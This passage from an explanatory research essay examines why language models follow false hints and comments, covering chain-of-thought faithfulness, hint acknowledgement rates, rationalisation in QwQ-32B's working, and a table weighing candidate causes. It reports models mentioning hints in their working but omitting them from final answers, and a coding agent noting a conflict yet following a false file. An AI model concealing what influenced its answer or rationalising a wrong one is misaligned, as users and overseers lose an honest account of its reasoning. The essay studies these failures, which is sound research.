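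The exact rates are less certain. Young classified the same cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.06).

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

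Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint looks helpful or harmful. Young describes a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A plausible false comment looks helpful, so a model might be especially unlikely to mention it, although the test didn't involve comments.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument, and the answer might depend on that argument. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. The paper tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

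The word "rationalisation" therefore describes only the text of DeepSeek-V3.2's sentence about a prototype debuting in 2008, and doesn't show that the model was trying to protect the date.

QwQ-32B's working is stronger evidence, because it shows the model looking for a way to justify the comment's answer of 12. But the model never settled on 12, so it wasn't defending an answer of its own. Lam and colleagues describe this as a bias towards rationalisation, which reasonably describes the working but doesn't establish what produced it.

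To test this, researchers would have to intervene, for example by changing the hint from 12 to 11 and checking whether the model invents a matching reason, or by removing the reason and checking whether the answer stays the same. Young describes earlier experiments of the second kind, in which researchers cut short Claude models' reasoning or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

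### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Results it predicts | Results it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | GPT-4o misses subtle contradictions; models accept false reports about events after their training | Claude Code reports a conflict and still follows the file; models correct a claim alone but not inside a task |
| Reading is easier than simulating | False hints do more harm on harder code; programmers accept half of the incorrect assertions | Models accept false dates and agents follow outdated conventions, which need no simulation |
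| Next-word training favours coherence | Base models lose accuracy after false statements; repeated words become more likely | One sentence reverses the agents' choices; a "verified source" outweighs a hedged one |
| Later training rewards task completion and faithfulness | Claude Code reports a conflict and still follows the file; models correct a claim alone but not inside a task | Base models already follow false statements; false comments still mislead models told to ignore them |
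| The explanation comes afterwards | QwQ-32B looks for a way to justify 12; working leaves out influential hints | Models give wrong answers without any explanation |

In the table, coherence means only a tendency to stay consistent with statements in the context. A broader sense of coherence could also explain why models correct a false claim when it appears alone but not when it is part of a task. In ordinary text, a request for a literature review is usually followed by the review rather than a remark about the request, so a model could learn to respond the same way. But the theory that models write whatever usually comes next is hard to refute. Testing base models on the same tasks would at least show whether the behaviour depends on training after pretraining.

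Later training explains the most in this table, partly because it is the least specific cause. Once the results are known, one can explain many of them by saying that the model learned to do what the request seemed to want. Later training explains Claude Code's replies better than blindness does, but those replies could also reflect a judgement about where the project was heading rather than a trained habit.

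Several causes can contribute to one error. For example, a false comment about a function's return value makes a model more likely to give the wrong number, and a model that can't easily work out what the code returns has little basis for correcting it. Nothing prompts the model to express uncertainty when the user asks only for a number, and if asked to explain its answer, it may justify the wrong one. Working step by step helps with the calculation, but the comment can still influence those steps.

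The evidence for these causes also comes from different models. Researchers found the attention heads behind entrainment in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' analysis of suppressed corrections relies mainly on Qwen3.5-9B. Kumar and Chopra's open models and Lampinen and colleagues' main model were larger, with 20 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the models behind the coding agents, is only behavioural, so it doesn't show what happened inside the models between reading the code and writing `print`.
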